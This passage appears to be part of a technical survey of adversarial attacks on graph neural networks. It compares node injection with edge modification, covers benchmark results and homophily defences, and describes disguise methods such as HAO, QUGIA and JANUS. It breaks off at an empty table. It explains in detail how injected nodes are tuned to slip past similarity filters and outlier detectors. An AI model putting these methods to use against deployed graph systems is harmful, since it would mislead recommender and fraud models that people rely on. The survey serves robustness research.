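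Both the 8.08% and the 3.7% come from injection attacks, so comparing them shows how much room for improvement the competition entries had left, not whether injection does more harm than modification. Part of the gap may come from hindsight, since Zou and colleagues published after the competition and tested TDGIA against its leading defences.

### Why models that use edges are open to injection

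Zou and colleagues also proved that every permutation-invariant model that is not structure-ignorant is attackable by injection (Lemma 4.1). This means that for any such model, there is some graph where adding nodes changes the prediction for an existing node. A model is permutation invariant if renumbering the nodes does not change any node's prediction, which is true of ordinary GNNs. It is structure-ignorant if its predictions depend only on node features, not on edges.

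A construction shows why. If the model uses edges, there must be two graphs with the same features but different edges, $G_1 = (A_1, F)$ and $G_2 = (A_2, F)$, on which it makes different predictions for some node $i$. We can then build a larger graph $G$ by joining $G_1$ and $G_2$ at node $i$. Every other node appears twice, once with its edges from $G_1$ and once with its edges from $G_2$, and no edge connects the two sets of copies.

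An injector can turn either $G_1$ or $G_2$ into $G$ by adding nodes, without changing anything in the starting graph. The model's predictions for node $i$ in $G_1$ and $G_2$ differ, so its single prediction for $i$ in $G$ cannot match both. Adding nodes therefore changes the prediction for at least one of the two starting graphs.

The lemma applies broadly, including to defended models that still use edges, but it is a weak measure of harm. If $G_1$ has $N$ nodes, the construction adds $N-1$ more, nearly doubling the graph. The lemma also doesn't identify which of the two starting graphs is vulnerable or imply that an injector can change every prediction on every graph.

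It has an interesting consequence for the comparison with modification. Getting from $G_1$ to $G_2$ takes only edge edits, so a model that is not structure-ignorant is, by definition, open to modification. The lemma therefore shows that any permutation-invariant model open to edge edits is open to injection too. The reverse does not hold. Consider a model that ignores edges but subtracts the average features of the whole graph before classifying each node. No edge edit can affect it, but an injected node can, by shifting the average. (A modifier who may change features can shift it as well.)

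A model that classifies each node from that node's own features alone is immune to injected nodes and edited edges, though an attacker who can modify those features can still mislead it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Cora, a network of this kind reached 61.75% accuracy, far below the 84.74% that the other models averaged on the clean graph but about the same as their average under attack.

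### Two scenarios in one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues designed the Graph Robustness Benchmark so that researchers could compare attacks and defences under common conditions. It has a modification scenario and an injection scenario, both with black-box evasion attacks and inductive learning. The datasets and the division into training and test nodes are also the same, but the budgets follow different rules:

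- A modifier may change a limited share $\gamma_e$ of the graph's edges.
- An injector may add up to $N_n$ nodes with up to $N_e$ edges each, and must keep their features within a set range.

Before the experiments, Zheng and colleagues standardise all features and then apply an arctangent, which squeezes the values into the range from −1 to 1. This limits how much an injector gains from extreme features. In Flickr, a graph of online images, the original values run from −0.90 to 269.96, so without rescaling an injector could have set every feature to nearly 270. The papers' features are also continuous numbers derived from the text, not the zeros and ones of the original Cora, so an injected node can have the fractional and negative values that Theorem 1 needs.

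The two scenarios also use different attacks. The benchmark has seven modification attacks and five injection attacks, but only four of the modification attacks can run on its largest graphs. One changes edges at random. DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, and FLIP changes edges according to node degree. The fourth, a version of PGD, changes random edges and then optimises the features of the target nodes, although the stated rules for modification attacks mention only edges. None of the four uses gradients to choose edges. Nettack and Metattack, which Zheng and colleagues classify as unable to scale, are missing from the baselines.

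Large graphs are hard for a modifier because there are so many possible edits. The Aminer citation graph from the KDD Cup has 659,574 nodes and so more than 200 billion pairs of nodes. An injector with 1,500 new nodes has about a billion possible edges to existing nodes, roughly 200 times fewer. If injection looks stronger on graphs of this size, the reason may be that nobody entered a strong modification attack.

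### What the injection results show

The benchmark paper reports injection results in detailed tables and modification results in charts. The table below shows the injector's limits when it targets all the test nodes. The share of new edges is the product of the two limits divided by the number of edges in the original graph. The last two columns give the average accuracy of the ten most robust models on each graph, without an attack and under the attack that lowered the average most.

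| Graph | Injected nodes | Edges per injected node | New edges as a share of existing edges | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60 | 20 | 23% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Citeseer | 90 | 20 | 43% | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Flickr | 600 | 100 | 13% | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| Reddit | 1,500 | 200 | 2.6% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Aminer | 1,500 | 100 | 5.2% | 66.6% | 60.8% |

The injector's edge budget varies widely relative to the size of the graph. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it can add nearly half as many edges as the graph already has, but on Reddit it can add only one edge for every 39 existing ones. The two graphs with the largest relative budgets also had the largest drops in accuracy, 10.0 and 8.7 points. But Aminer's models lost more accuracy than Flickr's, even though the relative budget was smaller on Aminer.

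These averages understate the harm to undefended models, because most of the ten models on each graph have some form of defence. On Reddit, GraphSAGE, a GNN with no special protection, fell from 95.16% to 85.98% under TDGIA. On Aminer, an ordinary graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell from 68.02% to 56.63%, though the result varied widely between runs. The plain GCN that most of the theory describes did not make the top ten on any graph.

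Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs, protected some models on Aminer much better than others. After this training, TDGIA reduced the accuracy of the same kind of attention network only from 67.93% to 67.69%, but it reduced the accuracy of TAGCN, another type of GNN, from 67.08% to 57.24%. Zheng and colleagues trained both models against injected nodes, using the same node and edge limits that applied to attackers on each third of the test set, so a defender who guessed the attack or its budget wrongly might do worse.

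The harm also depends on the degree of the targets. Zheng and colleagues discarded the 5% of nodes with the most links and the 5% with the fewest, divided the rest into three groups by degree, and drew test nodes from each. On Aminer, TDGIA lowered average accuracy on low-degree targets from 59.12% to 52.44%, but barely lowered it on high-degree targets, from 73.67% to 73.17%. This fits the way a GCN weights neighbours, since a new neighbour counts for less if a node already has many.

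Other results give less support to the idea that injection is powerful because an attacker can choose features freely. Against the ten models on Aminer, nodes with random features lowered the average to 65.75%, and PGD-optimised nodes lowered it to 65.86%, so optimising the features didn't help. These were mostly defended models, and the attacker had optimised against a surrogate GCN, so the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' comparison on undefended models. But it suggests that the advantage may not hold when the target differs from the surrogate.

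TDGIA's lead also depends on the graph. It did the most damage on Reddit and Aminer, but SPEIT, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the first-place solution in the KDD Cup, did the most on Cora, Citeseer and Flickr. On Flickr, TDGIA lowered the average by less than one point, about as much as random nodes did.

### Why the two sets of scores do not compare

The modification and injection scores are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset, because they depend on how much each attacker may change and the benchmark has no rule for converting one budget into the other. On Cora, the injector may add 60 nodes and 1,200 edges. If each injected node counts as one edit, as in Theorem 1, the modifier should get 60 edits, about 1.2% of the graph's edges. If each injected edge counts as one edit, the modifier should get 1,200. On Aminer, the modifier should get 1,500 edits under the first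 rule and 150,000 under the second.

The scoring adds another difficulty. To rank attacks, Zheng and colleagues sort the models from most to least accurate under each attack and give the model in place $i$ a weight proportional to $1/i^2$:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

With ten models, the most accurate one accounts for about 65% of the score. This is a sensible way to reward attacks that can beat strong defences, but it also means that a single robust model can change an attack's score substantially. Even models with the same name can differ between the two scenarios, because adversarial training may have used injection attacks in one and modification attacks in the other.

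Zheng and colleagues found that, within each scenario, the ranking of attacks and models stayed nearly the same across budgets. They conclude that a benchmark can reasonably use one budget. That works for ranking injection attacks against each other, but a ranking of injection against modification could change with the conversion rate alone.

### Recent studies

A fair test would run strong injection and modification attacks against the same models, with budgets matched in a stated unit. One candidate for the modification attack is PRBCD, introduced by Geisler and colleagues in 2021, which makes gradient-based edge edits feasible on large graphs by working on a random subset of the possible edges at a time. A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that run such a test.

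Recent injection papers match budgets, but mainly to compare injection attacks with each other. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) takes all its named baselines from injection research, including TDGIA and two attacks by Chen and colleagues. It also allows a competing attack that learns by querying the target model the same maximum number of queries as its own method. *PEANUT* (2026), which needs no surrogate model and so takes little compute to run, limits the connections of injected nodes and reports results competitive with or better than those of strong baselines under the same limits. However, a limit on injected nodes' connections does not by itself determine how many edits a modification attack should be allowed.

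Results from *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an injection attack on GNNs that use a language model to process text, show how much a mismatch in budgets could matter. On Cora, raising the attack's budget parameter from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the target's accuracy by about 12 points, from 73.99% to 62.02%. Removing any one of four components of the attack had a smaller effect, changing accuracy by less than 6 points at every budget and usually by less than 3.

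## Experiments against defences that remove dissimilar neighbours

The results so far mostly concern models with no defence, where an injector benefits from choosing features freely. That freedom also tends to make the new nodes unlike their neighbours, which a defender can use to detect them. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary injection attack does less harm than modification against a model that drops edges between dissimilar nodes. When they gave the injector a way to disguise its nodes, injection again did more harm. Which attack does more harm therefore depends on how far each attacker adapts to the defence.

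### How optimised features give an injected node away

Chen and colleagues measure the likeness of two nodes by the cosine similarity of their features, $\text{sim}(X_u, X_v) = X_u \cdot X_v / (\|X_u\|\,\|X_v\|)$. It is 1 when the two feature lists are proportional and 0 when two papers have no words in common, and it can be negative only if features can be. Their node-centric homophily compares a node with all its neighbours at once:

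$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}} X_j$$

The vector $r_u$ combines the neighbours using the same kind of degree-based weights as a GCN. This is the reason for preferring it to a comparison of the two ends of each edge, which ignores degree.

In a one-layer model, the node $w$ that replaces a modifier's edge between a target $u$ and a node $v$ begins as a scaled copy of $v$. Scaling doesn't affect cosine similarity, so at this point $w$ is exactly as similar to the target as $v$ is. PGD then lowers the features that support the target's correct class and raises those that count against it. Chen and colleagues prove, under assumptions discussed below, that the similarity never rises from one step to the next:

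$$\text{sim}(X_u, X_w)^{(t+1)} \le \text{sim}(X_u, X_w)^{(t)}$$

To see the size of the effect, suppose each paper has three features: a word typical of the target's topic, a word typical of another topic, and a word common to both. Features may range from −1 to 1. The target has features $(1, 0, 1)$, and the modifier connects it to a node $v$ with features $(0, 1, 1)$ and degree 11. The model's score for the correct class rises with the first feature, falls at the same rate with the second, and does not depend on the third.

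| New neighbour of the target | Features | Similarity to the target | Pull away from the correct class (modifier's edge = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing node $v$ | (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Injected node, matched to $v$ | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Injected node, partly optimised | (−0.25, 0.75, 0.5) | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| Injected node, fully optimised | (−1, 1, 0.5) | −0.24 | 4.0 |
| Injected node, disguised | (−0.77, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 3.5 |

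Full optimisation makes the new node four times as harmful as the modifier's edge, but also makes it unlike the target's other neighbours. A defender who drops every neighbour with a similarity of 0.1 or less would remove this node and keep the modifier's edge. In the last row, the attacker gets around this rule by raising the third feature, which the model ignores, and making the first slightly less extreme. The node then just passes the filter and keeps almost 90% of its effect.

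The same pattern appeared in real graphs when Chen and colleagues plotted the homophily of all nodes before and after an attack. Injection produced a separate group of nodes with homophily values outside the original distribution, while modification changed the distribution only a little.

### How homophily defences work

A homophily defence acts on this difference by removing or down-weighting edges between dissimilar nodes. One of the simplest, Jaccard-GCN, cleans the graph before the model sees it. It compares the words of each linked pair of papers and deletes the edge if the overlap is too small. GNNGuard, a defence published in 2020, does its filtering inside the network, at every layer. Chen and colleagues write the general form as the usual layer with a switch on each neighbour:

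$$H_u^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_k \cdot \rho(\{\mathbb{1}_{\text{con}}(u,v)\, H_v^{(k-1)} : v \in \mathcal{N}(u) \cup \{u\}\})\big)$$

The switch $\mathbb{1}_{\text{con}}(u,v)$ is 0 when the similarity of $u$ and $v$ is at or below a threshold, and 1 otherwise. A neighbour whose switch is 0 contributes nothing, however extreme its features are.

The released version of GNNGuard compares every pair of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs, so two faster alternatives were built for the experiments. EGuard checks only pairs that share an edge and gives more weight to more similar neighbours. RGAT applies a similarity threshold to a graph attention network and adds layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation between layers.

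These defences worked well against injection on Cora. Averaged over all the attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests, including disguised ones designed to get past the filter, a plain GCN had an accuracy of 36.62%, while the three homophily defences had accuracies between 64.27% and 66.57%. On clean data, the defences' accuracies ranged from 83.58% to 85.75%, close to the GCN's 84.99%.

In a direct comparison against GNNGuard, ordinary injection did little or no damage, while modification still changed the model's predictions for some nodes.

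Chen and colleagues gave the defenders some help by running a PGD attack and choosing each threshold to work well on both clean and attacked data. They usually settled on 0.1, with 0.15 or 0.2 for some models and graphs. A defender who had never seen the attack would have to guess which threshold to use.

### What Theorem 2 proves

Chen and colleagues' second theorem states the reversal formally. It considers an injection attack that applies the plural mapping $\mathcal{M}_2$ to an edge-adding modification attack and then runs PGD on a linear surrogate model. Let $s_G$ be the lowest similarity between any two connected nodes in the clean graph, and let $g_\theta$ be a model that removes every edge with similarity $s_G$ or less. Then

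$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(g_\theta(\mathcal{M}_2(G'_{\text{GMA}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(g_\theta(G'_{\text{GMA}})\big) \ge 0$$

A higher attack loss means less harm, so against this defence injection does no more harm than the modification attack from which it came.

The theorem assumes that the features encode the label. With $C$ classes, a node has the value 1 in the entry for its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ in every other entry. A classifier could therefore predict the label from a node's own features alone. Real features are far less informative, which is why a network that ignores the edges does much worse on Cora than one that uses them.

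The proof compares the similarity of the injected edge, $\tau_{\text{GIA}}$, with that of the modifier's edge, $\tau_{\text{GMA}}$. Since optimisation only lowers similarity, $\tau_{\text{GIA}} \le \tau_{\text{GMA}}$, which leaves three possibilities:

- Both values are at or below $s_G$, and the defence removes both edges.
- Only $\tau_{\text{GIA}}$ is at or below $s_G$, and the defence removes only the injected edge.
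- Both values are above $s_G$, and both edges survive.

If the defence removes neither edge, the injected node should do at least as much harm as the modifier's edge, which would contradict the theorem. Chen and colleagues dismiss this case as "unlikely to happen", because PGD could go on lowering the similarity. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but one who does would stop just above the threshold.

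The theorem is also weaker than the experiment suggests. (This point and the next follow from its definitions, not from a published critique.) With these idealised features, nodes of the same class always have similarity 1 and nodes of different classes always have similarity $-1/(C-1)$. If the clean graph has at least one edge between classes, $s_G$ equals $-1/(C-1)$ and the defence removes every edge between classes, including any the modifier adds. If it has none, $s_G$ equals 1 and the defence removes every edge in the graph. In either case, both attacks lose their harmful edges and do equal harm, so the theorem holds only with equality. Modification can be strictly more harmful only with more varied features, where some nodes of different classes are similar enough for the edges between them to survive.

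An injector who knows the threshold can do more harm than a modifier even in the idealised setting. In an example with two classes, the target has features $(1, -1)$ and the clean graph has at least one edge between classes, so $s_G = -1$. A new node with features $(-1, 0.9)$ has a similarity of about −0.999 to the target, so it passes the filter, and it has 95% of the pull of the most harmful node possible. The filter removes every edge that a modifier adds between classes.

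Raising the threshold to 0 would stop this attacker, because with only these two features any node similar to the target also supports its correct class. In the three-feature example, however, the attacker raised similarity through a word that had no effect on the classification, and a citation graph with more than a thousand words offers many more chances to do this.

### The Harmonious Adversarial Objective

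Chen and colleagues see the weakness of ordinary injection partly as a flaw in how researchers evaluate models. If a simple filter can spot the damage an attack does to a graph, a model with that filter looks robust without being so. They therefore propose homophily unnoticeability, a new requirement that the distribution of $h_u$ over the attacked graph stay within a set distance of the original.

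Enforcing this as a hard rule doesn't work well, because an attack that optimises freely ends up breaking it with every edge, and the rule would then delete them all. The Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) instead adds a reward for similarity to the attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^h_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|} \sum_{w \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_w$$

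The second term is the average homophily of the injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Because $h_w$ is differentiable in the features, the attacker can use PGD to optimise both terms together. In the three-feature example, HAO would favour the disguised node, since raising the third feature increases similarity without weakening the attack.

HAO works with most injection attacks because it changes only the objective. Chen and colleagues combined it with TDGIA and with their own methods, including ATDGIA, a variant of TDGIA, and AGIA, which alternates between optimising edges and features. They also tried using the homophily term when choosing edges, but it made the attack worse, so they set its weight there to zero and disguised the injected nodes through their features alone.

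Their third theorem states that, under the conditions of Theorem 2, an attack with HAO changes the homophily distribution no more than one without it, and so does at least as much harm to a model with a homophily defence. The stated condition is only that $\lambda$ is greater than zero, which is too weak. In the proof, each update to a new node follows the sign of

$$I^k_{uw} \cdot [-1, 1]^T + \lambda\, [1, -1]^T$$

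where $I^k_{uw}$ is the new node's influence on the target. The proof says that optimisation stops when the two terms cancel, but as written they cancel only if $\lambda = I^k_{uw}$. If $\lambda$ is larger, every update makes the new node more like the target. The node then passes the filter and reinforces the correct prediction, which is worse for the attacker than having the edge removed. In practice, Chen and colleagues avoided this by trying values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8 and keeping those that didn't weaken the attack on the surrogate model.

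### Results with and without the disguise

Chen and colleagues tested these attacks on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, Arxiv, Aminer, Reddit and the co-purchase graph Computers. They describe 38 defence models, although three are plain networks and most of the others are variants of a few designs. The surrogate was a three-layer GCN.

The table below shows their results for attacks on all test nodes. "Combined" defences add layer normalisation, adversarial training or both to a model, usually one that already has some protection. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that ignores edges.

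| Graph | Defence group | Clean | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Network without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Homophily | 85.74% | 83.44% | 56.95% | 61.75% |
| Cora | Combined | 87.29% | 85.72% | 79.45% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer | Homophily | 74.85% | 74.76% | 60.91% | 65.55% |
| Citeseer | Combined | 75.87% | 75.26% | 72.51% | 65.55% |
| Computers | Homophily | 93.17% | 88.32% | 74.77% | 84.14% |
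| Computers | Combined | 93.32% | 91.40% | 90.42% | 84.14% |
| Arxiv | Homophily | 70.77% | 64.49% | 49.36% | 52.49% |
| Arxiv | Combined | 71.40% | 70.97% | 63.57% | 52.49% |

On all four graphs, the disguised attack left the best homophily defence less accurate than a network with no access to the edges. On Cora, ATDGIA with HAO was stronger than TDGIA and reduced the best homophily defence to 42.18%. The combined defences were much more robust and stayed more accurate than the network without edges in every row.

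Each figure is the accuracy of the best model in its group, and the best model can change between columns. On Cora, for example, the best homophily defence is RGAT on the clean graph, GNNGuard under TDGIA, and RGAT again once HAO is added. GNNGuard's accuracy falls from 83.61% on the clean graph to 83.44% under TDGIA and 50.79% with HAO, while RGAT's falls from 85.74% to 81.79% and then 56.95%. TDGIA without HAO therefore lowered GNNGuard's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, but RGAT's by about four.

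The 79.45% for combined defences on Cora comes from a GCN with layer normalisation and adversarial training but no similarity filter. That model scored 79.31% under TDGIA without HAO, so adding HAO made no real difference. HAO did lower the score of the best model with a filter, EGuard with the same two additions, from 83.13% to 77.93%. Layer normalisation and adversarial training therefore seem to provide most of the protection against disguised nodes, while the filter helps mainly against undisguised ones.

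The combined defences did worse when the attacker concentrated on fewer targets. In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues selected 800 target nodes on each of four graphs. On Aminer, with 150 injected nodes, TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best combined defence from 66.97% to 54.82%. Adding HAO to TDGIA lowered it to 29.94%, slightly below the 32.80% of a network without edges. On Reddit, the best combined defence still had 88.66% accuracy against TDGIA with HAO.

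### What the disguise costs

HAO weakens an attack against models that don't filter out dissimilar neighbours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and show that it grows with $\lambda$. The trade-off also affects some defended models, such as RobustGCN, which has no similarity filter. On Cora, adding HAO to TDGIA raised RobustGCN's accuracy from 71.34% to 73.38%.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* measured the trade-off on several graphs while testing its own attack, QUGIA. The table below gives the scores for Cora with continuous features, where the attacker could add new nodes equal to 5% of the graph. Each score is an average over three models, and a lower score means more harm. The paper calls the scores accuracies, but some of its values reach 1.000, so the scores are probably relative to the accuracy on clean data.

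| Attack | Undefended models | Homophily defences |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.874 | 0.989 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 0.929 | 0.902 |
| ATDGIA | 0.849 | 0.985 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| AGIA | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| AGIA with HAO | 0.877 | 0.828 |
| QUGIA | 0.765 | 0.742 |

If the scores are relative, HAO removed nearly half of the damage that TDGIA did to undefended models, but it weakened ATDGIA and AGIA much less. Those two attacks lost two or three points against undefended models and gained about 16 against homophily defences. An attacker who can't tell whether the target filters its neighbours would probably accept that trade-off.

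### QUGIA and JANUS

Two attacks from 2025 avoid an explicit trade-off by starting from realistic features. QUGIA begins with an exact copy of the target's features, so the new node starts with a similarity of 1, and then changes only a fixed number of entries. It moves each changed entry to whichever end of the feature range is further away. After each trial, the attacker queries the target model and keeps the new version only if the attack loss has fallen. QUGIA chooses which entries to change next using a running estimate of which ones have helped, and it explores less over time.

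QUGIA connects the new node, an altered copy of the target, to the target and to some of the target's neighbours. On a homophilous graph, those neighbours resemble the target and therefore the new node. One new node can then cause the model to misclassify several connected papers while still resembling them.

In the table above, QUGIA does more harm than any other attack in both columns, and the homophily defences give no visible protection against it. The result was similar on the original Cora graph, where features are 0 or 1, with QUGIA scoring 0.815 against undefended models and 0.818 against defended ones. HAO is less effective on graphs with binary features, probably because it relies on gradients, which suit continuous features better. The comparison isn't entirely even, because QUGIA could query the model it was attacking, while the gradient-based attacks had to use a surrogate, though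 it had the same architecture as the target.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, treat injection as the task of generating realistic nodes. A reinforcement learning agent creates each new node and its edges, with a reward for increasing the target model's loss. A first penalty compares the new node's features $x$ with those of real nodes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ sampled near the target:

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j \|x - x_j\|^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \gamma_j \ge 0, \;\; \sum_j \gamma_j = 1$$

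The paper presents this as an optimal transport distance, which measures how much weight must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. As written, the minimum puts all the weight on the closest real node, so the penalty is the squared distance to that node. Training uses a smoothed version. A second penalty comes from a discriminator that scores whole graphs instead of single nodes and is meant to detect patterns that only become visible across many injected nodes.

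With a single new node and a single edge, JANUS raised a GCN's error rate on Citeseer from 25.1% to 66.9%, while TDGIA raised it to 44.2%. On the same graph, with many more injected nodes, GNNGuard's error rate was 45.8% under TDGIA, 49.6% under TDGIA with HAO, and 60.4% under JANUS. Zhang and colleagues don't give GNNGuard's error rate before the attack, so the GNNGuard figures rank the attacks but don't show how much damage each one did.

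The GNNGuard test also used a very large budget. The attacker added 1,000 nodes with two edges each to a graph of 3,327 nodes and 4,732 edges, increasing the number of nodes by 30% and edges by 42%. Growth on that scale would be hard to miss in most real systems, even if each added node looks natural.

Zhang and colleagues argue that stealth makes an attack stronger. When they removed both penalties, the error rate on an undefended GCN fell from 66.9% to 43.2%. An unrestricted attacker could choose any node that a restricted one could, so the penalties probably help by steering the agent towards a region where harmful nodes are easier to find. The same explanation may apply to QUGIA's lead on undefended models. The trade-off in HAO would then come partly from the limits of current search methods, although an attacker with a perfect search would still face it.

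### Detecting the injected nodes

An attack that passes a similarity filter may still be easy to detect, because a defender can also look for unusual nodes and delete them instead of judging each edge. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a co-purchase graph from the Open Graph Benchmark with an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. It splits the data at random values until each point is isolated, and treats points that need few splits as suspicious.

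The result is an AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random injected node as more suspicious than a random real one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector reached 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO and 0.48 for JANUS. So a general-purpose detector can still flag a node that HAO has disguised well enough to pass a homophily defence, because HAO makes the node similar to its neighbours but not necessarily typical of the data as a whole.

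The evidence for JANUS comes from one graph and one detector, and the detector was not part of a defence that the attack had to overcome. A detector trained on examples of JANUS nodes, or one that also used edges or nodes' arrival times, might do better. Modification attacks add no nodes, so a defender must look for suspicious edges or altered features among those of legitimate nodes.

### Graphs in which neighbours have different labels

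Chen and colleagues tested two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which neighbours tend to have different labels. The pattern on Chameleon was much the same as on Cora, although both the defence and the disguise might be expected to fail there because homophily defences assume that connected nodes are alike. The best homophily defence scored 61.89% without an attack, 61.95% under TDGIA and 46.36% once the attacker added HAO. A network without edges scored 50.15%.

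They found this surprising and suggested that GNNs may learn a hidden form of homophily, such as similar mixtures of labels around each node. A simpler explanation, suggested by their own statistics, is that the filter and HAO both work with features, and these graphs are about as homophilous in features as Cora. Average feature homophily is 0.62 for Chameleon and 0.58 for Squirrel, against 0.59 for Cora. Only their label homophily is low, at 0.26 for Chameleon and 0.23 for Squirrel, against 0.81 for Cora. A graph whose edges mostly join nodes with dissimilar features would be a better test.

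The defence sacrificed more accuracy on these graphs. On clean Squirrel data, the best homophily defence reached 37.33%, while the best robust model overall reached 43.88%. On Cora the gap was only 0.26 points. HAO was also less reliable. On Squirrel, it weakened all five injection attacks against the best robust model, by 0.4 to 4.3 points.

### Adaptive attacks and the case for modification

HAO is an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* shows how much adaptation can also strengthen modification attacks. It surveyed 49 defences, chose seven popular ones before any experiments began, and attacked them by adding and removing edges. The seven included Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard. The attacker knew everything about the model, including its defence.

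All seven defences were less robust than their original papers reported. Most improved little or not at all on an undefended GCN, and some did worse. The paper notes that defences that filter edges have an obvious weakness, because an attacker can limit the search to edges the filter will accept.

When a filter removes an edge, small changes to that edge no longer affect the model's output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether the edge would be useful. The paper's solution is to switch off or soften the filter while searching for edges, then test the finished attack against the complete defence.

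The choice of attack loss also matters. Many attacks maximise the model's training loss, but a higher training loss doesn't always mean more errors. The adaptive attacks on whole test sets mostly use a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, capped so that the attacker doesn't use edits on nodes the model already misclassifies.

The modification attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison had none of these improvements. It chose edges by their effect on an undefended surrogate model, without accounting for the similarity filter. They ran the injection attack first without HAO and then with HAO disguising the injected nodes. They found that injection with HAO does more harm than modification against homophily defences, but only the injection attack was adapted to those defences.

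A modifier could adapt similarly, by adding a homophily term to the loss or considering only nodes similar enough to the target. It would have less freedom than an injector, because it would need to find real nodes that have similar features to the target but belong to another class. The number of such nodes depends on the graph and the threshold. There may be plenty at a low threshold, but a high one could leave the modifier with few useful edges, while an injector can still design a node to fit. A higher threshold also removes more genuine edges, which limits how far a defender can raise it.

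## Tests with limited access, real text and real accounts

Most of the attackers described so far could see the whole graph and give new nodes any feature values within a set range. Someone who registers a fake account or submits a fake paper sees less of the graph, has to write readable text, and may need another person's agreement to form a link. Several studies have tested injection attacks under one or two of these limits, and the damage ranged from almost none to nearly total.

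### Querying the model

An attacker who cannot inspect a model may still be able to query it and improve a fake node by trial and error, as QUGIA does. In *Cluster Attack*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who sees only part of the graph and can read the model's scores for the nodes in that part. The attacker has four fake nodes and can link each victim to only one of them. The method groups victims that the model is likely to misclassify when they are linked to the same fake node.

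On Cora, the model gave victims the attacker's chosen label 99% of the time when there were three victims and 72% of the time when there were ten. The rates for a version of Nettack adapted to injection were 68% and 70%, so the lead shrank from 31 percentage points to 2 once several victims had to share a fake node.

The attack needed many queries. *Cluster Attack* sets the number of queries at the total number of victims and fake nodes, multiplied by the number of features. With Cora's 1,433 features, this gives about 10,000 queries for three victims and 20,000 for ten. The attack still worked well with 40% of that number. On a live service, though, each query would mean editing a fake account and then reading the model's score for someone else's account, and the service may never display that score.

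In *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (2022), a class project at UCLA, Zhou, Dong and colleagues let the attacker see only the predicted label, not the scores. They studied graph classification, where the model gives one label to a whole graph. On COIL-DEL, a collection of small graphs that represent objects, adding 10% more nodes changed the label of about 52% of the graphs that the model had classified correctly, and adding 20% changed about 71%. The attack used roughly 540 to 820 queries per graph.

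The attack was much cruder on two other collections. In one, a set of molecules, the average graph has 32 edges, but the attack flipped between 128 and 186. In the other, a set of actor networks, the average graph has 54 edges, and the attack flipped between 104 and 192. With a 10% budget, two thirds of the successes on the actor networks came from attaching the new nodes, before the search began.

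The July 2026 paper *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* uses a much smaller budget of one new node and one edge per target. Its attack, TIRBA, learns from changes in the model's scores, but the paper does not state how many queries this takes. On Cora, TIRBA raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 19.80% to 63.80%, while the best competing injection attack reached 47.97%. On PubMed, TIRBA raised the rate from 23.70% to 88.76%. A node with random features, which requires no queries or optimisation, produced about 60% of that increase, raising the rate to 62.80%.

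TIRBA's new nodes also differ from the papers in Cora, because their features can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only recording whether a paper contains a given word.

### One query and many weak links

*PEANUT* needs only one query. The attacker reads the model's outputs for every node, then calculates which links from new nodes should shift those outputs the most. The new nodes' features can all be zero. When the attacker added new nodes equal to 5% of Cora's node count, the accuracy of a linear GCN fell by 41.6 points from 86.9%. TDGIA and ATDGIA lowered it by 16.0 and 28.3 points. With a 1% budget, PEANUT lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, less than either TDGIA or ATDGIA.

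The large drop depends on giving links fractional strengths, although a real account either follows another or doesn't. The attack limits the links' combined strength, not their number, so a new node can attach weakly to much of the graph. Random links of this kind lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, so most of the damage comes from allowing them rather than from the attack's calculation. *PEANUT* also includes a version with all-or-nothing links, but leaves improving it to future work.

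The Jaccard defence, a simple filter, stopped most of the attack. With its threshold set at 0.05, the same 5% budget lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, although the filter had already lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The new nodes in this test had features copied at random from real papers.

The attack also works on models that predict a property of a whole graph. On AQSOL, a collection of molecules, adding five nodes raised the prediction error from 1.5 to 8.2 with calculated links and to 9.7 with random ones. To attack such a model, the attacker must see its internal node representations before the model combines them into one. A molecule with five featureless atoms and fractional bonds can't exist, so the result is mainly a warning about software that accepts malformed input, and *PEANUT* recommends checking the input. Road networks are a more natural case, because traffic models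 do use weighted links. But on the largest of three road networks, random links did more harm than calculated ones at every budget.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | What the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
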